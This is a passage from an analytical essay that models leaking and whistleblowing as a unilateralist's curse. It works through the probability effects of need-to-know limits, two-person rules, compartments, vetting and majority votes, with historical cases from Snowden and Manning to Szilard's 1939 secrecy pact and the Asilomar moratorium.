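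Others keep quiet because they expect nobody to believe them. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models British health service staff who disclose wrongdoing only if they think the chance of being believed is high enough. Suppose an insider gains 10 if believed, loses 2 by speaking up either way, and loses another 6 in punishment if not believed. Speaking up is then worthwhile only if the chance of being believed is above 50%. This may be why Ellsberg insists that leakers need documents. An insider who favours release but has no proof will stay silent, and so will look just like one who opposes it.

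In the worst case, the insiders with the most power are protecting themselves. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, an employment tribunal found in 2025 that the chairman and three directors had secretly planned to remove a chief executive who had made legally protected disclosures. They called the plan Project Countess and later deleted messages and documents. The disclosures weren't leaks, because the law allowed them. But if the chief executive had polled the leadership about the common good, four of the people polled would have had something to hide.

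### What the leaker can't see

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, complained that Snowden "thinks he's smarter and has a higher morality than the rest of us", setting Snowden's judgement against that of every other American (Common Dreams, 2013). As an application of the unilateralist's curse, this comparison counts too many people. Nearly all of them knew nothing about the surveillance programmes, so their silence was no evidence that the programmes should stay secret. Only disagreement from people who knew about the programmes would have been informative.

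Walzer makes a better argument. He says officials also decide under uncertainty, but they have analysts and advisers, and their coworkers watch what they do. A whistleblower usually decides alone, and the public can't see how carefully she has thought about what might go wrong. He asks whether she is "a good worrier". He thinks conscience may be enough to justify refusing to fight in a war, but it can't by itself justify a decision that affects many other people.

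Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents. Reading them at one a minute would have taken about six years of full-time work, so she can't have judged the value of releasing each one. Ellsberg, by contrast, had helped write the study he leaked. Aftergood condemns WikiLeaks for publishing the names of Afghans who had cooperated with American forces, which put them at risk of Taliban reprisals.

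Sagar (2015) argues in *Against Moral Absolutism* that leaks are sometimes justified because the usual alternatives are weak. Congress and the courts depend on the executive for information and expertise, and an independent panel would have to work in secret too, so the public would have no good reason to trust it. But leakers act for citizens who never authorised them, so Sagar thinks they should have clear and convincing evidence that officials have abused their authority by breaking the law. They should also avoid placing a disproportionate burden on national security and reveal no more than overseers and citizens need.

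In Sagar's view, Snowden failed this test. All three branches of government had approved the programmes, and he exposed methods of foreign surveillance that could have served legitimate purposes. Publication can also take a choice away from the public. If citizens learn that their government is eavesdropping on German leaders and decide they approve, it is too late, because the Germans have learned of it too.

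Critics have attacked both the test and the verdict. *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015) accuses Sagar of caricaturing Snowden and barely mentioning Snowden's own words. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, finds the condition about harm too vague to use, although he accepts that Snowden's documents easily count as good evidence. The condition about breaking the law is also weak, because secrecy can prevent full scrutiny of whether a programme is legal. According to *The Public Interest Defense*, a federal court ruled some of the NSA's programmes unconstitutional after Snowden's disclosures. A leaker who had relied on the government's own legal view would not have disclosed those programmes.

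Walzer leaves the final judgement to fellow citizens, who can make it only after the leak. That gives little help to an insider who has to decide beforehand, but Walzer's view of punishment might help more. He would punish leakers even when the secrecy was unjust, but would make the punishment milder the more brutal or undemocratic the exposed conduct was. In the model, this would raise the threshold for leaking a lot when a secret deserves protection and only a little when it hides a serious wrong.

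### Ninety good secrets and ten bad ones

A hypothetical organisation with a hundred secrets shows why that difference in thresholds matters. The organisation is right to keep ninety of them, and each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking any one of these. The other ten conceal wrongdoing, and each insider has a 2% chance of leaking any one of those. The table applies the leak formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to both kinds.

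| Insiders who know each secret | Rightly kept secrets that leak, out of 90 | Wrongly kept secrets that leak, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 35 | 10 |

When the number of insiders grows from fifty to five hundred, the share of leaked secrets that should have stayed secret rises from less than half to more than three-quarters, even though each insider judges just as well as before. This is because once every wrongly kept secret has leaked, additional insiders can add only harmful leaks.

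If a harmful leak does as much damage as a beneficial one does good, the best number of insiders is about 42. If the damage is more than about 2.2 times the good, every additional insider makes things worse, starting with the first. The second case probably applies to a weapons laboratory but not to a company whose most sensitive legitimate secret is next year's product line.

Deference also prevents far fewer justified disclosures in the larger group. If all five hundred insiders became half as likely to leak anything, harmful leaks would fall from 35 to 20, and 9.9 of the ten wrongly kept secrets would still come out. If fifty insiders did the same, harmful leaks would fall from 4.4 to 2.2, but the number of wrongly kept secrets that came out would fall from 6.4 to 4.

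All of this depends on insiders being twenty times as likely to leak a wrongly kept secret as a rightly kept one. Ellsberg's estimate suggests that 2% may be too high a value of p for wrongly kept secrets. If one in ten of them comes out and fifty people know each one, p is only about 0.2%. If p stays at 0.1% for rightly kept secrets, fifty insiders would release about four rightly kept secrets and one wrongly kept one.

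Some leakers don't distinguish between rightly and wrongly kept secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks, National Security, and Freedom of the Press* (2012) describes WikiLeaks as having targeted legitimate and illegitimate secrets "with equal vigor". If the fifty insiders in the original example leaked just as often but chose their secrets at random, they would reveal about twelve that were rightly kept and only one that wasn't.

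### Editors as a second judgement

An insider who lacks the full context can ask someone else to review the material before it becomes public. Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave his documents to journalists, who could choose what to publish, instead of posting them all himself. The National Coalition for History notes that newspapers and magazines printed only a very small part of the Pentagon Papers, though this was partly due to haste and the conditions under which the papers were copied.

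When an insider leaks through an editor, both must favour publication. Suppose an editor would publish 20% of the rightly kept secrets that insiders bring in and 80% of the wrongly kept ones. In the organisation with five hundred insiders, the number of rightly kept secrets that become public then falls from 35 to 7, and of wrongly kept ones from 10 to 8.

This works only if the insider accepts the editor's decision. The results below assume that the insider instead keeps trying other outlets until one agrees, and that the editors judge independently.

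| Outlets | Rightly kept secrets published, out of 90 | Wrongly kept secrets published, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 13 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 24 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 10 |

With ten outlets, the editors make hardly any difference, because any one of them can publish alone, so the curse now applies to the press instead of the insiders. Real editors share professional norms and often make the same mistakes, so competition probably weakens their judgement less than the table suggests.

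Sagar writes that Snowden was "livid" when *The Washington Post* sought legal advice about publishing his leak. Snowden then approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who pressed *The Guardian* to publish without hearing out the government. Walzer approves of Snowden's choice of established newspapers, but not of his also sharing information with the *South China Morning Post*, because Snowden had no reason to think that paper cared about American democracy.

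Editors also have less independent information than assumed in the table, because the leaker chooses which documents they see. Sagar therefore thinks editors have a duty to consult the government before publishing, since officials may know of an unrelated operation that depends on the same methods. Greenwald calls this kind of deference fearful and obsequious. Consultation gives officials a chance to exaggerate the danger, but without it editors learn only what the leaker already knows.

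Competition among publishers protects beneficial leaks as well as harmful ones. When the government went to court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg gave copies to *The Washington Post* and 17 other papers. If *The New York Times* had been the only possible publisher, a single injunction could have kept the study secret while it was in force.

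## How much does limiting access help?

Limiting access helps a lot against lone leakers, but much less when many insiders share a grievance. If each insider has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, cutting their number from 100 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak from about 39% to about 10%. If a leak requires two willing people, the chance is at most about 9% with 100 insiders and 0.5% with 20.

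Under a need-to-know rule, only people whose work requires a secret may see it, which lowers N, the number of insiders. Compartments divide a secret so that each insider knows only part of it, which limits how much one person can release. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive step, such as copying files.

### What each measure does to the odds

The effect of need-to-know restrictions follows from the leak formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each person's chance of leaking (p) is 0.5%, cutting the number of people with access (N) to a fifth makes a leak about a quarter as likely.

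Suppose an organisation instead keeps all 100 insiders but divides the secret into five compartments, with 20 people knowing each one. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 39%, but any given compartment has only a 9.5% chance of leaking, and the chance that all five leak is about 1 in 127,000.

The benefit of dividing a secret into five parts depends on how the harm is spread among them. If each part would do a fifth of the harm, the expected harm falls by about three-quarters. If the parts are dangerous only in combination, the risk almost disappears. If one part would do all the harm, the only benefit is that eighty fewer people know that part.

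Someone usually has to know the whole secret, though. If five managers know every part, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one leaks, so nearly all the remaining risk to the complete secret comes from them.

Insiders who know only part of a secret may also estimate V\* badly because they lack context. Greater uncertainty raises p for a grave secret, so compartments could make each person more likely to leak, although each leak would reveal less.

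For a two-person rule, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two of the N insiders are willing. That is whatever remains after subtracting the chance that nobody is willing and the chance that exactly one person is:

P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

With p at 0.5%, P₂ is 9.0% for 100 insiders and 0.45% for 20. When N × p is small, P₂ is roughly (N × p)²/2, so limiting numbers and requiring two people work well together. Cutting N from 100 to 20 makes a lone leak about four times less likely and a joint leak about twenty times less likely.

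These are upper limits, because two willing people still have to find each other. If the 100 insiders work in fifty fixed pairs and can act only with their partners, the chance that at least one pair consists of two willing people is 0.12%. Looking for an accomplice outside the pair is dangerous, because any given colleague is 99.5% likely to be unwilling and may report the approach.

### When insiders share a grievance

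The formula for two people assumes that insiders are independent, but a scandal can make many of them willing at once.

Suppose p is 0.1% in nineteen years out of twenty, but rises to 8.1% in the twentieth, when insiders learn that management has lied to them. The average is still 0.5%. The table compares this with a constant p of 0.5%.

| Who must be willing | Constant p, N = 100 | Constant p, N = 20 | Occasional scandal, N = 100 | Occasional scandal, N = 20 |
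|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one insider | 39% | 9.5% | 14% | 6.0% |
| Any two insiders | 9.0% | 0.45% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Two fixed partners | 0.12% | 0.025% | 1.4% | 0.32% |

When willingness comes mostly from scandals, a lone leak is less likely on average than when p is constant, as in the earlier scandal example. But a joint leak among 20 insiders is more than five times as likely, and a leak by fixed partners is more than ten times as likely. A willing insider's partner has a 6.6% chance of also being willing, compared with 0.5% when p is constant.

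A two-person rule therefore protects well against one person's unusual estimate, which is what causes the unilateralist's curse. It protects much less well when people share a reason to be angry, but in that case the leakers are also more likely to have a point.

Insiders sometimes act together. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes, though nobody in a survey of nuclear security experts rated such conspiracies as highly credible. Most of the crimes they discuss are thefts, sabotage or violence, so the 10% is not an estimate for leaks motivated by conscience, but it is a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes insiders act independently.

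### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered compartmentalizing information the heart of its security. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their jobs and nothing else.

Many of the scientists hated this. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American bomb effort, complained that compartments kept researchers from learning things they needed and delayed the work. Richard Feynman, who led a group doing calculations at Los Alamos, recalled that its young technicians worked slowly until Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them what the numbers were for. They then began inventing better methods, and the group finished nine problems in three months, after taking nine months over the previous three. (The group also reorganised how it ran the calculations, so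 the explanation doesn't deserve all the credit.)

Compartments also created a safety risk. According to Feynman, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what the material could do, and a visiting physicist found them handling it in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident. Nobody at the plant could correct the mistake without knowing part of the secret.

Groves let the scientists at Los Alamos talk to one another much more freely than he let people at the other sites. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, both worked there. Stricter limits on what each scientist could learn might have reduced what Fuchs and Hall could reveal, but the people designing the bomb had to understand it, so Groves could tighten those limits only so far.

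### Wider sharing after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official commission blamed American agencies for hoarding information that might have helped them disrupt the plot. It argued that need-to-know rules rested on an outdated assumption that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefits of wider sharing. Agencies then began to share much more.

Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave documents to WikiLeaks, benefited from this change. From a base in Iraq, Manning could read diplomatic cables from American embassies all over the world, and leaked about 250,000 of them. Most had nothing to do with Iraq.

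Sharing a document widely can create a substantial risk of a leak even when each reader is very unlikely to leak it. If 500,000 people can read a document and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 39%, the same as with 100 insiders who each have a 0.5% chance.

In *The Death of Secrecy* (2011), Miller accepts that need-to-know had been too restrictive, but argues that the "need to share" reform went too far the other way, and calls for a middle course in which agencies decide with whom to share. Two senior diplomats told Miller they would no longer put anything sensitive in their reports. Miller expected others to switch to secure phone calls and restricted messages, which historians and most analysts would never see.

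Miller was writing soon after the leak, and two diplomats are a small sample. But the prediction describes a real problem with sharing too widely. Once people expect leaks, they stop writing things down, so the analysts the sharing was meant to help get less information than before.

*Secrecy in U.S. National Security* (Bruce, Beaghley and Jameson, 2018) traces the problem back to the origins of the American secrecy system in the years after the Second World War, when there were far fewer secrets, far fewer people had clearances, and agencies kept secrets on paper in safes. Paper files in a safe limit how much one person can carry away, even without a rule. A computer network removes that limit unless somebody deliberately restores it.

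### How many people have access?

A security clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. According to FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, 4,917,751 people had US clearances on 1 October 2012. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) reports that the total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4,249,053 in fiscal year 2015.

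Many people eligible for access to classified information don't have it. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 eligible people on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, including about 1.25 million at the top-secret level.

The distinction matters when a government claims to have tightened access. Aftergood (2015), in *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*, reports that the US removed more than 635,000 clearances in fiscal year 2014, but the number of people with actual access fell by only 164,000. Removing the other clearances did not lower N for any secret at the time, but it did reduce the number of people agencies could quickly give access.

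More recent figures cover only the Department of War. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, puts the department's eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal year 2026, and the number of people with access at between 2.2 and 2.4 million over the last several years. These numbers aren't comparable with the 2019 count. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) says that the department's data include people who have left but remain eligible, and omit four intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

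*Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Those statistics included processing times as well as counts of people, so the totals above may be more reliable than that, but their last few digits mean very little.

These totals don't give N for a particular secret, because need-to-know rules should keep most people with a top-secret clearance away from most top-secret documents. To estimate its own risk, an organisation has to count the people who can actually open each file.

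### The NSA's two-person rule

After Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that about 1,000 system administrators had access similar to Snowden's in parts of the agency's network. Most were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) summarises Alexander's view of the problem as too many people having access.

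Alexander announced a two-person rule, but reports differed on what it would cover. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes an account in which every attempt to access sensitive information would need a second check, as some intelligence agencies already required. Sampson's *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak* describes a rule about copying data to portable devices, similar to one the military adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures.

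The effect of a two-person rule depends on which step it covers. RAND's two-official rule for the Pentagon Papers covered only who could read them. A rule about copying would have applied when Daniel Ellsberg photocopied them, though no such rule can remove what people already know.

In a group as large as the NSA's, a two-person rule depends almost entirely on willing people failing to find each other. If p were 0.5%, which is surely too high for the agency, about five of the 1,000 administrators would be willing to leak in a given year. There would be a 99% chance of having at least one willing administrator and a 96% chance of having at least two. But if each administrator could act only with a fixed partner, the chance of having a pair in which both were willing would be 1.2%.

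Techdirt objected that the agency was making whistleblowing harder instead of reconsidering the surveillance. A two-person rule obstructs justified leaks, but perhaps less than reducing the number of people with access does. Suppose p is 0.5% for a secret that should be kept and 2% for one that shouldn't.

| Arrangement | Rightly kept secret leaks | Wrongly kept secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 insiders, any one can leak | 39% | 87% |
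| 20 insiders, any one can leak | 9.5% | 33% |
| 100 insiders, any two can leak | 9.0% | 60% |

Cutting the number of insiders to 20 protects the rightly kept secret about as well as requiring two people to leak together. But the wrongly kept secret is nearly twice as likely to come out under the two-person rule. Each insider is four times as likely to leak it as the rightly kept one, so any given pair is sixteen times as likely to be willing. The rule's advantage depends on how easily dissenters can find each other. With fixed partners, the wrongly kept secret would come out only 2% of the time.

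### Who is left to notice a mistake?

Cutting access also removes people who might have told management that the secrecy was wrong, without leaking anything. If each insider has a 5% chance of noticing a mistake and raising it internally, the chance that at least one does is 99% with 100 insiders and 64% with 20. If compartments also hide most of the project from each insider, so that each one's chance falls to 1%, the chance that any of the 20 speaks up is 18%.

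A two-person rule avoids this drawback, because everyone can still read the material and object to it. But it slows down routine work, since two people must be available for each sensitive step. It seems best suited to actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying an entire archive.

Restrictions can also raise p by making insiders resentful. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Sabotage out of revenge differs from a leak of conscience, but someone who feels mistrusted may also be readier to believe the worst about the employer's secrets.

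If an organisation cuts its insiders from 100 to 20, resentment would have to raise p from 0.5% to about 2.5% before a leak became as likely as it was at the start. Need-to-know can therefore reduce the risk even if it causes considerable resentment. Resentment could more easily cancel the benefit of a two-person rule for all 100 insiders. If willing people can find each other, an increase in p to about 1.4% is enough to bring the chance of a leak back to 39%.

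An organisation can reduce this risk by dropping rules that achieve nothing. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or counterproductive. They add that employees typically ignore rules they consider senseless, which can make them careless about the rest. They also recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible action, which cost little and may give dissenters an alternative to the press.

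### Guards are insiders too

Hiring more people to watch the insiders can backfire. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, makes this argument about nuclear sites, where the obvious response to the September 2001 attacks was to add guards. An extra aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if another engine fails, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers.

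Sagan describes two other ways extra guards can reduce security. Guards may put in less effort because they expect colleagues to deal with any problem, and everyone may take more risks because the site seems safer.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated these ideas and found that infiltration by disloyal guards could make extra hiring counterproductive, and that reduced effort made the effect worse. Overconfidence alone did not make hiring counterproductive. As managers hired guards, the simulated site became safer at first and then less safe, because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew. The simulation is built from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that they are coherent but not how often the problems they describe occur at real sites.

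Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there are no public data on how strong these effects are, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to assumptions. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A force of two guards is then the most effective, at 84%, and a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, a force of five is the most effective, at 92%, and larger forces become less effective only slowly. Bunn finds this version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces.

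The argument also applies to secrets when auditors and security staff can read the material they protect. Adding ten such people to a group of 20 insiders raises the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 14%, if their p is also 0.5%. The additional staff reduce the risk only if their presence lowers everyone's p by at least a third. They would not add to N if they could monitor who opened a file but could not read it.

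Bunn also points out that a small group may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Suppose an organisation has to double its insiders from 20 to 40 to introduce one. If the rule works, the chance of a leak falls from 9.5% to at most 1.7%. If the rule fails completely, for example because people neglect it, the chance rises to 18%. The expansion therefore lowers the overall risk if the rule is at least slightly more likely to work than not.

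### Vetting

An employer can also try to lower p by choosing insiders carefully. Vetting once meant a background check followed by another every few years. The United States has largely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which relies on automated record checks throughout a person's employment. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the main investigating agency retired the old reinvestigation product at the end of June 2026. It also says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because vetting was slow and burdensome.

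Vetting is better at finding debts and criminal convictions, which leave records, than an unusual opinion about the value of releasing a secret, which usually doesn't. Bunn and Sagan warn that screening for loyalty, or for ties to hostile groups, will miss people who make bad decisions in pursuit of "a distorted vision of the public good". An employer would see the unilateralist this way. People also change after they are hired, and working on a secret project may itself change them.

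If vetting does lower p, the effect depends on whom it excludes. In the earlier example, an organisation had ninety rightly kept secrets and ten wrongly kept ones, and fifty insiders leaked about 4.4 of the rightly kept secrets and 6.4 of the others. Suppose vetting excludes people with poor judgement, which halves p for the rightly kept secrets and leaves it unchanged for the wrongly kept ones. Harmful leaks then fall to about 2.2, and the number of wrongly kept secrets leaked stays at about 6.4.

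Now suppose vetting favours people who never question their employers. It might halve p for the rightly kept secrets but cut it from 2% to 0.4% for the wrongly kept ones. Harmful leaks again fall to 2.2, but only 1.8 of the wrongly kept secrets come out. An employer who counted only harmful leaks would think the two policies equally good.

Such vetting may also exclude people who would have raised objections internally, and the organisation then loses those objections. Refining the questions can't easily prevent this, because a record of challenging a previous employer could be evidence of either recklessness or good judgement. To tell which, vetters would need to find out whether the person tried to resolve the matter privately, had evidence, and turned out to be right, and they can't learn that from an automated check of records.

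## Can staff decide together whether to keep a secret?

Staff can judge whether to keep a secret much better together than separately, but any of them can still leak it after a joint decision. In the simplest model, five people deciding by majority vote wrongly release a harmful secret 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any one of them can act alone. Getting outvoted staff to abide by the result is harder. American physicists failed to secure this kind of compliance in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, partly because journal editors agreed not to print what a committee wanted held back.

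### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose five insiders independently judge whether to release a secret, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under each rule, they release it if a given number of them are in favour. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong decision when release would be harmful (V\* = −1) and when it would be beneficial (V\* = +1).

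| Insiders who must favour release | Harmful secret comes out | Beneficial secret stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

If release requires unanimous agreement, staff almost never release the harmful secret, but they release the beneficial one only 42% of the time, because any one insider who underestimates the value of release can block it. Such insiders, called spoilers, can be as well-meaning as leakers. Bostrom and colleagues note that when the United States vetoed a United Nations resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks.

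As a group grows, majority voting becomes more reliable, but requiring unanimity becomes less reliable. With eleven insiders, a majority is wrong about either secret 0.4% of the time, but requiring unanimity blocks the beneficial release 85% of the time. Li and Xu reach a similar conclusion in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* about projects that need everyone's approval. The proposer has to persuade only the person least likely to accept the project.

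In the model used earlier, across many secrets of which half ought to come out, requiring unanimity does no better than letting anyone act alone. Both rules achieve 53% of the possible gain, while a majority vote achieves 88%.

A stricter rule makes sense if wrongful release is much worse than wrongful silence. If the two secrets in the table are equally common, requiring four votes beats a simple majority once a wrongful release is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful silence. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when a wrongful release is about 150 times as bad. Releasing a method for making a weapon might be that harmful, but releasing a company's unflattering test results surely wouldn't be.

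### The losers can still leak

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in a unilateralist situation should promote a majority vote, accept the result and encourage others to do the same. The vote removes the curse only if those who lose it comply.

With five insiders, the chance that the harmful secret comes out rises from 3% to 10% if a tenth of those outvoted leak anyway, and to 34% if half do.

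The problem is worse in a large group, even though its vote is more reliable. In a group of a hundred insiders, a majority would almost never vote to release the harmful secret, but about sixteen people would. If each of them has a 10% chance of leaking it anyway, the secret comes out about 80% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that nation from the vote, since the other nations are giving up the freedom to ignore the result and it is not. Excluding an insider from a vote about a secret achieves less, because the insider still knows the secret and has a new grievance.

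A decision to keep a secret is also less final than a decision to release it, because those who wanted release can ask for another vote. If the five insiders voted once a year and judged the matter afresh each time, they would have a 27% chance of releasing the harmful secret within ten years. The real risk is probably lower, since people tend to repeat their earlier judgements. Still, an organisation that allows repeated votes may want to require more than a bare majority for release.

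### Szilard's pact

Before he complained about the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation, the physicist Leo Szilard had spent years trying to organise secrecy himself. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), dates the attempt to 1935, when Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he feared was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

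In January 1939 Szilard learned of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and, like Joseph Rotblat, saw that it might make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and responded "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant taking every precaution. They disagreed about how to act under uncertainty as well as about the physics.

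On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might soon send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller then met to discuss whether to stop publication. Fermi disliked the idea, but the other two outvoted him and he agreed to abide by the majority. The agreement broke down when they heard about the French article. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was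 possible.

At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, joined in. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

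Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news release had already announced the discovery. But the release described a different, harmless effect. Szilard explained this, but Joliot-Curie answered that he favoured publishing at once. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal instead to one American letter that had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

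Weart describes several other considerations. The French team believed in open science and expected an atomic bomb to be many years away. They needed credit for their discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They also thought manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany anyway.

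Some of these are predictions that somebody else would publish, not judgements about V\*. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If each of ten laboratories is 90% likely to keep a pact of secrecy, all ten keep it only 35% of the time, so even a laboratory that wants secrecy has little reason to give up the chance to publish first.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. Weart considers the collapse of Szilard's plan a disaster, but publication helped to start the British programme as well as the German one, so it is hard to say whether the V\* of publication was negative.

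### What changed in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. When Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed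 the course of the war.

Informal requests for secrecy still missed some people. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by the Berkeley scientists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step towards making plutonium. They published because they hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, not because they overrated the value of release. A voluntary pact can't restrain people who don't know what it covers, and explaining what it covers may reveal the secret.

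Around the same time, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. He wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him sensitive papers on fission. Breit circulated each paper to a panel of physicists and told the editor whether to print it. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as "purely voluntary" and very successful.

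The most important change was probably in who could release a result. Szilard's pact needed every laboratory to stay silent, so one refusal was enough to end it. Under Breit's arrangement, a physicist who disagreed still needed a journal to publish the result, and the journals had agreed to consult the committee. Physicists could have gone to a newspaper, but they would have gained much less professional credit.

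Scientists also gave up less by staying silent than they had before. European rivals were no longer publishing, and Breit expected to print the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Opinions about V\* had shifted too. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Because these changes all happened within about a year, we can't tell from the episode which mattered most.

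The committee's success is also less impressive than it sounds, because most American physicists soon joined secret war work and the number of papers sent to it fell almost to zero. By then the secret depended mainly on employers' rules.

### The DNA moratorium

Biologists made a joint decision in 1974, though it was about experiments rather than secrets. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the results might be dangerous. In slides published by NIH (2022), the US medical research agency, the biologist David Baltimore recalls that the National Academy of Sciences was slow to respond, so the biochemist Paul Berg called a few colleagues and they wrote a statement in a day.

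The statement asked scientists everywhere to suspend experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The moratorium held until February 1975, when 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines. Unlike Szilard's group in 1939, these scientists had a partner in the European Molecular Biology Organization, which *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits with a key role in issuing guidelines on both continents.

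Only two people, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, warned against the final statement at Asilomar, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). They feared that regulating risks nobody could measure would bring police into the laboratory. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes Watson as later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

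Watson could attack the decision in public without undoing it, but someone who argues publicly against keeping a particular secret may give it away. Berg's group could explain its concerns in *Science* and *Nature* because describing the hazard didn't create it. A biologist who wanted to defy the moratorium needed a laboratory and time, while an insider can leak a file in minutes. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept temporary limits on their work, but weak evidence that they would keep a secret against their own judgement.

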